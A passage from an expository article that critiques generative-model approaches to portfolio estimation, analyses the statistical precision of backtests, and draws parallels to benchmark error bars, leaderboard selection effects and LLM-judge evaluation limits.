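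A ban on short sales adds another kind of sensitivity. *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with two stocks, the minimum-variance portfolio then holds both only if their correlation is below the ratio of the lower volatility to the higher. Otherwise everything goes into the less volatile stock. Suppose A has a volatility of 20%, B has 21% and the correlation is 0.95, just below the ratio of 0.952. The minimum-variance portfolio is 98% A. At a generated correlation of 0.90 it would be 74% A. The portfolio's true volatility would again hardly change, but an investor who retrained the generator regularly could trade back and forth for no benefit.

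Ovalle and colleagues propose shrinking the correlations that cause these jumps. In their simulations, a method that ignored the correlations gave the best balance of risk and stability when all stocks had similar volatilities. A method that used them did better when volatilities differed, because it avoided the riskiest stocks.

### Rescaling the components

Dividing each component by its volatility before training gives them all a variance of 1, so they count equally in the training loss. The investor multiplies the volatilities back in afterwards. This removes the mismatch, but the investor has to estimate the components, and the smallest ones in a sample are largely noise. In the earlier example of 500 uncorrelated stocks, the last component had a sample variance of 0.14 and a true variance of 1. A generator trained on rescaled data would reproduce the 0.14, and the optimiser would take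 as large a position in that component as before.

Cetingoz and Lehalle deal with this by rescaling only the components that stand out from noise. They apply the following procedure to 433 American stocks, using 3,020 days of returns from 2010 to 2021:

1. Standardise each stock's returns and compute the principal components.
2. Keep the components whose eigenvalues exceed the Marchenko-Pastur limit for pure noise, here 1.90. This leaves 16 components with 58.9% of the variance.
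3. Rescale these components to a variance of 1. (The printed formula divides by the eigenvalue, but this requires its square root.)
4. Sort the components into three groups with similar behaviour and train one GAN per group on 63-day stretches of returns.
5. Fit a heavy-tailed Student t distribution to what is left of each stock's returns, treating these residuals as independent across stocks and days.
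6. Generate components and residuals, add them together, and restore each stock's sample mean and volatility.

Sharing a GAN among similar components gives each network more data to learn from. But the expected returns are still the sample means, so the procedure does not reduce the largest source of error in a mean-variance portfolio. An ordinary factor model would give essentially the same covariance matrix, as was true of the diffusion factor model. The networks also add extremes and volatility clusters, but the mean-variance objective does not account for them.

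The procedure reduces noise in the covariance matrix by replacing the 417 remaining components with independent residuals. Whether this lowers the total error depends on how close the actual residuals are to independent. The number of components to keep is also uncertain, and Cetingoz and Lehalle note that a different way of fitting the noise limit would have kept 44.

The generator's correlation matrices had a median distance of 16.4 from the matrix of the following period, 2022 to May 2024, compared with 13.2 for Ledoit and Wolf's linear shrinkage and 21.0 for a matrix in which all correlations are equal. Simulation noise accounts for some of the generator's distance, since each generated matrix came from a history of limited length. Still, this test gives no reason to prefer the generator to shrinkage for estimating correlations.

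They tested a simple long-short strategy rather than optimised portfolios, which would have required too much computation. The strategy buys the 20% of stocks with the lowest returns over the past few days and sells short the 20% with the highest. With a five-day window, its Sharpe ratio was 0.75 in the training period and 0.77 afterwards. In the generated histories, its median Sharpe ratio was 0.08, and 95% of the values fell between −0.46 and 0.83. A long-only version had a median of 1.02 in the generated histories, close to the 1.15 in the training data. The generator may fail to reproduce the long-short profit partly because it draws each stock's residuals independently from day to day, so they have no tendency to reverse.

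A factor structure is still valuable, because estimating the leading components accurately is not enough to make the inverse covariance matrix accurate. For example, the covariance error bound for Chen and colleagues' diffusion factor model is a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 150, an error of 1% is 1.5. A component with a true variance of 2 could then appear to have a variance of 0.5, and the investor would hold four times as much of it as they should. Modelling the residuals prevents this by setting a floor, since if every stock has some independent variance, no component can have a variance below the smallest of these amounts. The floor protects the investor from false hedges, but it also makes a good hedge look worse than it is when two stocks are close substitutes.

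### Training on the portfolio's results

Another approach, decision-focused learning, trains the generator on the quality of the resulting portfolio. *Diffusion-DFL* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate possible returns for the next day from recent prices and trading volumes, and an optimiser then chooses a long-only portfolio. The training loss is the negative of the mean-variance objective for that portfolio, calculated on the day's actual returns. The method differentiates the conditions that define the optimal portfolio, and so computes how a change in the generator would have changed the loss.

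Tracing that change through every denoising step took about 60 gigabytes of memory. Another version needed only 0.13 gigabytes and led to similarly good decisions. It weights the ordinary diffusion loss for each generated return according to how making that return more likely would affect the portfolio.

Portfolio training addresses the mismatch. When an investor knows Σ but makes an error e in the means, the loss is e′Σ⁻¹e/(2γ), so errors in low-variance components matter most. Fonseca describes a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that decision-focused training weights forecast errors by the inverse covariance matrix this way. A model trained like this can produce better portfolios despite a larger average forecast error.

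However, portfolio training does not remove estimation error, because the training loss still uses past returns. Suppose a generator has no predictive signals and is flexible enough to lead the optimiser to any permitted portfolio. Training will then select the portfolio with the best average result in the past. Apart from a small difference in how the loss measures risk, this is the plug-in portfolio under the same constraints. Any improvement on it must come from useful signals, limits on the generator, or stopping training early.

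The portfolio loss can also be hard to train on. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) warns that this loss can give noisy or vanishing gradients, especially where the objective is nearly flat around the best portfolio, so it adds an ordinary forecasting loss. Koa, Li and Huang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Modeling for Stochastic Discount Factor Portfolios*, also combine a portfolio loss with a diffusion loss, although their diffusion model cleans up internal summaries of prices and news instead of generating returns. In both cases, the user has to choose how to weight the two losses. Choosing the weights by past performance gives the method another chance to fit noise.

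### Optimising against a set of generators

An investor can also leave the generator unchanged and choose a portfolio that would do reasonably well even if the generator were somewhat wrong. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, consider every generator whose network parameters lie within a distance ρ of the trained ones. The investor picks the portfolio with the highest worst-case utility across these generators.

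The generator turns a fixed set of random inputs into return scenarios. The algorithm then finds the small change in the generator's parameters that would hurt the current portfolio most, regenerates the scenarios with that change, and adjusts the portfolio to do better on them. It repeats this many times. For larger values of ρ, a slower version searches for the worst generator over several steps.

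If the generator is a normal distribution with a known covariance matrix and only the assets' means can be adjusted, the method reduces to the robust optimisation described earlier. The penalty on expected return is ρ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a fully invested portfolio, this penalty is smallest when all the weights are equal. Like resampling, the method therefore relies on the best portfolio being more diversified than the optimiser's usual choice.

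Zhang and Li prove that the worst-case utility, less an allowance for simulation error, is very likely no higher than the true utility. The allowance depends on the range of permitted portfolios, not on the size of the network. They assume that at least one generator within the distance ρ produces exactly the true distribution of returns, which an investor cannot check. A distance between network parameters also has no fixed financial meaning, since networks with different parameters can generate the same returns.

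The investor must therefore choose ρ some other way. Zhang and Li used performance over 100 days of held-out returns, which is enough data to compare portfolios' volatility but too little to estimate their expected returns well. In a controlled test with a known true generator, the robust portfolios' apparent utility no longer exceeded their true utility, but their true utility was almost the same as that of the ordinary portfolios.

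## What the portfolio experiments show

Several research groups have built portfolios from generated returns and tested them on later market data. Most report that these portfolios did better than the alternatives. Longer tests give stronger evidence, because the Sharpe ratio is calculated from the average return, which can be estimated more precisely only with more years of data.

### How precisely a backtest measures a Sharpe ratio

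A backtest applies a strategy to past data as if an investor had followed it at the time. Daily returns measure a portfolio's volatility σ well, so nearly all the error in its Sharpe ratio comes from the average return, which has a standard error of σ/√Y after Y years. Dividing by σ gives

standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/√Y.

With 18 years of returns, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 0.24, so a portfolio with a measured ratio of 0.8 could have a true ratio of 0.4 or 1.2.

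Comparing two portfolios over the same years is more precise, because much of the same luck affects both. If their returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios over Y years is about √(2(1 − ρ)/Y). Over 18 years, it is 0.24 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.15 at 0.8 and 0.07 at 0.95.

Researchers also try many settings and tend to report the best, which is the optimizer's curse applied to strategies instead of assets. The table shows the Sharpe ratio that the best of several independent strategies would reach on average if all of them were worthless.

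| Length of test | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trading days | 1.59 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 15 months | 0.89 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 18 years | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio as a correction in 2014. It estimates the probability that a strategy's true ratio exceeds the value in the "best of" columns, allowing for skewed and heavy-tailed returns. A ratio of 0.8 over 18 years is 3.4 standard errors above zero. If it is the best of 100 independent tries, however, it is only 0.9 standard errors above the corresponding value, 0.59, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 81%. To calculate this, one must know how many settings the researchers tried, including those they abandoned.

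### A simulated market with 2,048 assets

Chen and colleagues first tested their diffusion model on simulated returns, whose true distribution they knew. They drew returns on 2,048 assets from 16 factors plus independent noise, trained the model on part of the data and generated 8,192 new return vectors. They then compared the 16 leading principal components of the generated returns with the true ones. The errors below measure the distance between the two sets, where zero is a perfect match.

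| Real observations | Error from generated returns | Error from real returns | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.247 | 0.274 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.202 | 0.218 | 1.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 1.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.110 | 0.109 | 1.0 |
| 8,192 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 1.0 |

The last column shows how many real observations would give the same error without a generator, estimated by interpolating between the rows. With 512 observations, using the generator reduces error about as much as having 40% more real data, but by 4,096 observations it no longer helps.

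The gain at 512 observations is about twice the variation between five training runs. The error from real returns does not vary between runs, so the five runs probably used the same simulated data, and the gain on another sample could be larger or smaller. Ordinary principal components are also a modest benchmark, because the simulated assets have very different amounts of noise and a conventional factor analysis would give the noisier assets less influence.

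Chen and colleagues report errors in the leading components and eigenvalues. These errors can be small even when errors in the low-variance components make the portfolio perform badly. Since they knew the true means and covariances, they could instead have calculated the exact loss of a portfolio built from the generated returns.

### Eighteen years of American shares

Chen and colleagues ran the longest real-data test discussed here, using daily returns on 512 large American companies from May 2001 to April 2024. Each May they trained the model on the previous five years, chose a portfolio, and held its weights fixed for the next twelve months by rebalancing daily. The portfolio had to be fully invested, with each weight between −5% and 5%. Risk aversion γ was 3, and trading costs were 0.2% of the amount traded.

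The table shows the results for different combinations of real and generated inputs. Trading is the total value of purchases and sales in a year, as a multiple of the portfolio's value.

| Means | Covariances | Trading per year | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 38 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Real | Real, shrunk | 32 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Generated | Real | 23 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
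| Real | Generated | 17 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Generated | Generated | 18 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Generated | Generated, shrunk | 16 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Equal weights | – | 3 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Versions of the paper report different ratios before costs for the portfolios based on real data. One gives 0.40 for the sample estimates and 0.46 with a shrunk covariance matrix, instead of 0.61 and 0.64. The higher figures fit the stated trading cost. Trading 38 times the portfolio's value at 0.2% costs 7.6 percentage points a year, which matches the fall in average return from 8.7% to 1.1%. The choice matters because with the higher figures, the sample estimates beat equal weighting before costs, and the generator's lead over them shrinks from 0.58 to 0.37. The row with generated means and real covariances is inconsistent with the stated trading cost, since its return falls by 9.4 points, twice what its trading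 implies.

The fully generated portfolio beat equal weighting by 0.52 before costs and 0.36 after. If the two portfolios' returns have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8, the lead after costs is between 1.5 and 2.4 standard errors. That is respectable evidence if Chen and colleagues settled on their design before seeing the results, but much weaker if they chose it from many designs they had tried.

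### Where the gain came from

Most of the gain comes from the generated covariances. Using them with real means raises the Sharpe ratio before costs by 0.23, and replacing the real means with generated ones adds another 0.14. At a risk aversion of 5, the two gains are 0.28 and 0.08, though one version of the paper reports a gain of only 0.01 from generated means at that risk aversion.

After costs, the generated covariances raise the ratio by 0.54, and more than half of this gain comes from lower trading costs. A backtest measures trading volume almost exactly, so this part of the gain is not luck. Trading costs fall because the positions are smaller. With 512 stocks, a limit of 5% per stock still allows long and short positions totalling more than 25 times the investor's wealth. An equally weighted portfolio, whose positions total exactly the investor's wealth, needs trades worth 3.3 times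 the portfolio a year to keep its weights fixed. The sample estimates lead to trades worth 38 times the portfolio a year, which suggests positions of perhaps eight to ten times wealth, against four or five times for the generated estimates. A stricter limit on total positions would also have cut these costs, without a generator.

It is less certain that the generated covariance matrix is more accurate. With real means, the portfolio based on it was more volatile (14.8%) than the one based on the shrunk real matrix (13.4%). It did better because its average return before costs was higher, at 12.4% compared with 8.5%. An optimiser may accept more risk for more return, so higher volatility alone does not show that the generated matrix is less accurate. But the evidence that it is more accurate is a difference in average returns, which is hard to estimate precisely from 18 years of data.

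The simulation also gives little reason to expect better leading components in this test. In the simulation, the gain disappeared once the model had twice as many observations as assets, and this test has 1,250 days of returns, 2.4 times the number of stocks. The comparison is rough because real returns are messier than simulated ones, but something other than the leading components probably explains much of the improvement.

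One candidate is the way Chen and colleagues prepare the data. Before training, they subtract each stock's sample mean and divide by its volatility, then replace the most extreme 2.5% of returns at each end with ordinary returns of the same sign. The standardised returns average zero, so the factor model's restriction on expected returns has almost no effect. If Chen and colleagues add the sample means back after generating, the generated means can differ from the sample means only because of the treatment of extreme returns and errors in the network or the simulation. Treating the extremes could well help, because a few extraordinary days can dominate a five-year average, but an investor could average the treated returns directly, without a generative model.

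Implicit shrinkage of the covariances is another possible explanation. The generator stops after 180 of its 200 denoising steps, so some independent noise remains in the returns and pulls the correlations towards zero. Shrinking the generated matrix further made the results slightly worse, as one would expect if the matrix had already been shrunk enough. Shrinkage of the means is a less likely explanation, because the ratio before costs fell from 0.61 to 0.55 when Chen and colleagues applied Jorion's method to the real means.

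The network they tested also differs from the one in their theory, which compresses the returns into a few factors. They sort the stocks by volatility and use a U-Net, a network designed for images, with about a billion parameters. Each five-year window contains about 640,000 returns. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether an explicit factor structure produces the gain.

Some fairly cheap comparisons would separate these explanations:

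| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Factor structure | An ordinary factor covariance matrix estimated from the same returns |
| Treatment of extreme returns | Sample means and covariances of the treated returns |
| Smaller positions | The same limit on total positions for every portfolio |
| More accurate covariances | Minimum-variance portfolios, judged by their volatility |

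The last comparison would be especially informative. If returns are roughly normal, 18 years of daily data give an estimate of volatility accurate to within about 1% of its value, so even a small improvement in the covariance matrix would be detectable. Heavy tails would make the error larger, but still far smaller than the error in a Sharpe ratio. Chen and colleagues used a suitable factor covariance matrix, POET, in another experiment but not in this one.

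The choice of stocks may also inflate the results. Chen and colleagues drop stocks with more than 5% of their returns missing and keep the 512 largest of the rest. If they did this once for the whole period, as the order of their steps suggests, the data leave out many companies that failed or were taken over. An investor in 2006 could not have known which companies these would be. Omitting them would raise the returns of all the portfolios, though not necessarily by the same amount.

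### Factor portfolios with a Sharpe ratio of 3.9

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues extract factors from the returns and combine them into the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. Factors based on generated data reach ratios of up to 3.9, about five times those of principal components from real data. If returns were normally distributed, a strategy with a true ratio of 3.9 would lose money in about one year in 21,000.

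The procedure probably explains why the figure is so high. Chen and colleagues use the training or generated data to choose how to form the factors, then apply that rule to the test data. As they describe it, the final weights maximise the Sharpe ratio of the factors extracted from the test data. The ratio is therefore in-sample, and an investor could not have known the weights in advance. If ten factors all had true mean excess returns of zero and the weights were fitted separately to each test year, the expected squared ratio would still be about 10, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2.

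This bias affects factors from real data too, so it does not explain the fivefold difference, and the generated factors may capture something useful. But the mean-variance portfolio used the same stocks and generator, and its ratio before costs was 0.98. Until someone chooses the factor weights using earlier data, that ratio is the better guide to what an investor could have earned.

### Fifteen months of Chinese shares

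Gao and colleagues tested a generator that uses each company's characteristics to forecast the next day's returns. They trained it on data from 2017 to 2023 and tested it from January 2024 to 9 April 2025, choosing a new portfolio of 118 Chinese stocks every day. They compared it with equal weighting and with portfolios based on sample estimates, James-Stein shrinkage and DCC-GARCH, a standard model in which volatilities and correlations change from day to day.

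Their Sharpe ratios are daily. Multiplying them by √250 gives these annual figures:

| Portfolio | Fees ignored | Fees deducted afterwards | Fees included in the optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 500 draws | 1.57 | 0.74 | 1.42 |
| Generator, 2,000 draws | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Sample estimates | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| James-Stein shrinkage | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| DCC-GARCH | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
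| Equal weights | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With 500 draws, trading fees cost the investor 0.058 percentage points of return a day, or about 14 points a year. Quadrupling the number of draws cut this cost by more than half, so much of the trading was a response to simulation noise. Once the optimiser takes fees into account, it trades only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and the number of draws hardly matters. The generator's portfolio then has the highest Sharpe ratio.

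Its lead over James-Stein shrinkage is 0.20. If the two portfolios have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of that lead over 15 months is 0.57. A lead of this size would need about 40 years of data to reach two standard errors.

The portfolios' volatilities are much easier to compare, and here the generator did worse. With fees included in the optimisation, its portfolio had a daily volatility of 1.11%, against 0.98% for James-Stein shrinkage and 0.97% for the sample estimates. Gao and colleagues assume a risk aversion of 100, which penalises the extra volatility heavily. As a result, despite its higher Sharpe ratio, the generator did worse on the mean-variance objective that the optimiser was maximising. Calculated from realised averages and variances, the objective was −0.51% a day for the generator with 2,000 draws and −0.40% for both of the others. The generator also scored lower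 than both in the other two columns.

Portfolios that limit the average loss on the worst 5% of days show the same pattern, with larger swings. With 500 draws, deducting fees cuts the generator's annual Sharpe ratio from 1.99 to 0.32. Including fees in the optimisation raises it to 1.44, and 2,000 draws give 1.52, compared with 1.28 for the sample estimates. Estimating rare losses takes more draws than estimating an average, so simulation noise does more harm.

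Gao and colleagues chose the network's settings by grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. They divided the data only into a training period and a test period. If the search used any data from the test period, the reported ratios are too high. Over 15 months, the best of ten worthless strategies would have a ratio of 1.4 on average.

### Choosing the number of characteristics

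*Factor Dimensionality and the Bias–Variance Tradeoff in Diffusion Portfolio Models* applies the same method to 200 American stocks, using monthly data from 2010 to 2025, and varies the number of characteristics from 1 to 350 in thirteen steps. With very few characteristics, the portfolios were spread widely across stocks and did no better than the conventional ones. With 18 or more, they earned higher cumulative returns than portfolios based on equal weighting, sample estimates or shrinkage, but with 350 they were concentrated in a few stocks and fell behind again.

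This pattern is consistent with underfitting at one end and overfitting at the other. But the study identifies the best number from returns in the test period, so those returns are no longer out of sample. An investor at the start of the test period would not have known whether to use 18, 170 or 350. Choosing the number on a separate validation period and testing only that choice would have avoided the problem.

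The comparison also contains a lot of simulation noise. Most of the portfolios use 200 draws for 200 stocks, so the covariance matrix of the draws has no inverse, and some combination of long and short positions appears riskless. The ban on short sales stops the optimiser from exploiting this fully. The estimated means are noisy too. For a stock with 8% monthly volatility, the average of 200 draws has a standard error of 0.57 percentage points a month, or nearly 7 points a year. The study repeated the test with 1,000 draws for 170 characteristics, and the generator again did better. That makes simulation noise a less likely explanation for the result, but both tests used the same months, so the generator may still have done better in those months by chance.

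### Robust portfolios in a market with a known generator

Zhang and Li ran an experiment that avoids the problem of short tests. They trained a GAN on the returns of 20 American stocks and treated it as the true market. They drew an artificial history from it, trained a second GAN on the first 800 days of that history, and scored the resulting portfolios with the original GAN. They did this with 20 random seeds.

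On average, the ordinary portfolio had a predicted utility of 1.03% a day and an actual utility of 0.45%. The robust portfolio, which guards against small changes in the generator's parameters, had a predicted utility of 0.28% and the same actual utility of 0.45%. Robust optimisation did lower risk, reducing the average loss on the worst 5% of days from 3.3% to 2.3%, and it raised the daily Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to 0.46.

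An investor who knew the original GAN would have had a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.58. Estimation error therefore left the ordinary portfolio's ratio about a third below what was achievable, even though the second GAN had the same architecture as the original. Real markets are probably much harder to model. A daily ratio of 0.58 is equivalent to an annual ratio of about 9, so the artificial market was far more predictable than any real one.

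For the test on real returns, Zhang and Li drew ten stocks at random from a group of 50 for each seed. They trained on 1,000 days, chose the degree of robustness on the next 100, and tested on the 100 after that. They dropped one seed because its GAN failed a check on output quality. Across the other 19, the robust portfolios had an average annual Sharpe ratio of 0.74, against 0.52 for the ordinary ones.

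If the runs for all 19 seeds cover the same 100 days, as the design suggests, they share the same market news, so adding seeds does not lengthen the test. A single run has a standard error of 1.59. The reduction in average daily volatility, from 1.86% to 1.34%, is much better evidence. It is consistent with the method favouring diversified portfolios, but equal weighting might have achieved the same reduction. Zhang and Li compare only portfolios based on the same GAN, so neither of their experiments can show whether a generator improves on conventional estimates.

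### Resemblance and improvement

Some of the evidence for generators is that their output looks like real data. Chen and colleagues, for instance, plot generated and actual returns for selected stocks and find that the distributions are close and the generated one is smoother. Other researchers check whether portfolios built from generated returns resemble those built from real ones, as Cetingoz and Lehalle did with their simple GAN.

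These checks can detect a broken generator, but they cannot show that a generator improves on the plug-in portfolio, because one that matched the sample perfectly would only reproduce that portfolio. A generator that reduces estimation error has to produce a different portfolio that performs better on new data. Resemblance matters more when the generated data is for testing software or for sharing without revealing the original records.

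Cetingoz and Lehalle propose a more demanding check, which involves retraining a generator on its own output:

1. Train the generator on real returns.
2. Draw an artificial history from it.
3. Train a new generator of the same type on that history.
4. Compare how a chosen strategy performs on the output of the two generators.

In step 3, the true distribution is known because it is the first generator's distribution. If the second generator gives very different results for the strategy, the training method cannot recover what the strategy depends on, even under ideal conditions, and we have little reason to trust the method with real returns. Zhang and Li's experiment with two GANs has the same structure, although they use it to study robust portfolios.

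A poor generator can pass the retraining test, because the test measures whether a model can learn its own distribution, which may differ from that of real returns. For example, if a generator draws each day's returns independently, its output will contain no reversals for a strategy that buys recent losers and sells recent winners to exploit. A second generator trained on that output will match it in this respect, even if real returns do reverse.

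A comparison with real data is therefore also necessary. Cetingoz and Lehalle use mean-reversion strategies to compare the generator with a block bootstrap, which builds histories from runs of consecutive real days. Days within a run keep their original order, so short-term reversals mostly survive. If a strategy is profitable on the block bootstrap but earns almost nothing on generated histories, either the generator has lost the pattern or the pattern arose by chance in the real data. Later data are needed to tell which. Their five-day long-short strategy did as well in the later period as in the training period, which points to a fault in the generator. The later period is less than two and a half years long, though, so the standard error of the strategy's Sharpe ratio there is about 0.65.

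### Independent replications

*Factor Dimensionality and the Bias–Variance Tradeoff in Diffusion Portfolio Models* comes closest to independently replicating any of these results. A different group applied Gao and colleagues' method to another country and to monthly instead of daily returns. Gao and colleagues cite it as further validation. It shows that the method can be made to work elsewhere, but only for some numbers of characteristics, which the study chose using the test returns.

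The American result of Chen and colleagues matters more because the test is long enough to provide some evidence. No independent group appears to have repeated it yet, but a replication should be feasible, since their code is public and most finance departments use the database the returns come from. The 200-stock study lists a comparison with Chen and colleagues' model as future work.

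## The same statistics in AI evaluation

Like investors, researchers who test language models estimate averages from small samples, pick the best performer and look for substitutes for scarce data. They can check these substitutes much faster than investors can, so their results help show what the substitutes can achieve.

### A benchmark score is a sample average

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. A model's true accuracy p is its average over that whole population. The score on n independent questions estimates it with

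standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a true accuracy of 70% and 500 questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.05 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many questions, just as halving the error in a mean return takes four times as many years.

Part of this error comes from which questions are in the test, and part from randomness in the model's answers. Asking the same questions repeatedly removes only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. Drawing more synthetic returns likewise removes only simulation noise.

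Related questions contain less information than independent ones. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made Miller's standard error three times as large, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found a similar effect for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Counting every answer as a separate observation gave the models clearly different ranks, but treating the subjects as the sample gave wider intervals that overlapped, and three models could have been in fourth place. The wider intervals are the right ones for estimating how the models would do on new subjects.

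### The top of the leaderboard

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each answers its own set of 500 questions. The highest of 20 independent normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model scores about 73.8%. This overstatement of 3.8 points is another case of the optimizer's curse.

Most leaderboards give every model the same questions. If any two models' results on a question have a correlation of 0.5, half of the error variance is common to all the scores. An easy set of questions then raises every score and does not affect which model wins, so the average overstatement falls by a factor of √2, to 2.7 points. Comparing two portfolios over the same years is more precise than over different years for the same reason. Each score on its own still has a standard error of 2.05 points.

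Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the overstatement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 systems had scores in February 2026. They drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, kept all the systems' results on each task together, and ranked the systems again. The new winner's score on the drawn tasks tends to exceed its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down because the full test is larger.

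By this method, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen systems had scores too close to tell apart. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 questions. In a simulation with known accuracies, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21.

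Companies add to the problem when they choose which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

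To test how much luck alone could change a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best also finds a better model, and the published score reflects both luck and the improvement in quality. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that gives little reason to doubt the experiment with identical copies.

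As with backtests, readers can correct for this selection only if they know how many versions a company tried. They can also rarely compare the score with another party's test of the same model. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few human ones

Human experts are expensive, so researchers often have a second language model, called the judge, grade the answers. Judges make systematic mistakes, and grading more answers with the same judge does not remove them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that needs no assumptions about how the judge works:

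estimate = average judge score on many answers + average of (human score − judge score) on a few.

Suppose a judge passes 84% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge passes 86% and human experts pass 81%. The judge's pass rate is 5 points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 79%.

The correction can add more noise than it removes if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adjusts the weight on the judge's scores according to how useful they are. With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. The same factor gave the variance that the best hedge could not remove from stock A, because the judge's score is in effect a hedge for the human one. The judge therefore multiplies the value of the human labels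 by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

This is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 2 for 0.71 and 5.3 for 0.9. It is the counterpart of a generator's amplification factor.

Cetingoz and Lehalle cite prediction-powered inference as a revival of older work on filling in missing data, and they see generating returns as the same kind of exercise. However, the correction does not make a synthetic estimate of the mean more accurate than the average real return. If an investor takes the generator's mean return and adds the gap between the average real return and that mean, the result is the average real return. The method gains accuracy only from matched pairs, in which the judge and the human grade the same answer, and a synthetic day has no matching real day.

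A generator that forecasts each day's return from the previous day's data provides pairs of forecasts and actual returns. But the investor would also need many days with a forecast and no known return, and every past day's return is already known. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also warns that the method is valid only if the predictions were made independently of the data used for inference. A generator trained on the same returns used to correct it breaks this condition.

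The method works better with real data on another asset. Suppose a stock with 20% volatility has traded for 10 years and has a correlation of 0.7 with an index that has 100 years of returns. The index shows whether those 10 years were unusually good or bad. Correcting for this lowers the standard error of the stock's mean from 6.3 points to 4.7, which is equivalent to having 18 years of returns on the stock. The gain assumes that both assets' means and their relationship stayed the same for a century.

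### The limit for a judge no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how large the saving in human labels can be when the model under test is at least as good as its judge. This is the usual situation with a newly released leading model. Their result requires several assumptions:

- human and judge scores are both simply right or wrong;
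- humans grade a random sample of the answers;
- the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions;
- the judge agrees with the human label at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

Under the first three assumptions, no method can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²). If the fourth also holds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2. Even with unlimited judge scores, researchers therefore need at least half as many human labels as they would without a judge.

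For example, suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and the judge agrees with the human label 90% of the time. In the most favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are failing right answers. It then fails 20% of the answers, half of which are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If half the judge's mistakes are on right answers and half are on wrong ones, the factor is only 1.25. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the humans 90% of the time but would save nothing.

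High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of two-choice questions right, and researchers use its answers as the answer key. Model X gets those questions right plus another 5% of the set, and model Y gets them right plus another 10%. X matches the key on 95% of the questions and Y on 90%, so Y ranks second even though it is more accurate. Judging a generator by how closely it resembles past returns can mislead an investor in a similar way.

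Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings from the correlations in two sets of real evaluations. On MMLU, the savings factor was often well below 2, and exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, it was always below 2. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the factor on MMLU, but not above 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test.

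The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the factor to 4. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that when researchers compare two versions of a system, the saving also depends on whether the judge makes similar errors on both. If the judge's errors change from one version to the next, researchers need new human labels to correct them.

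### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

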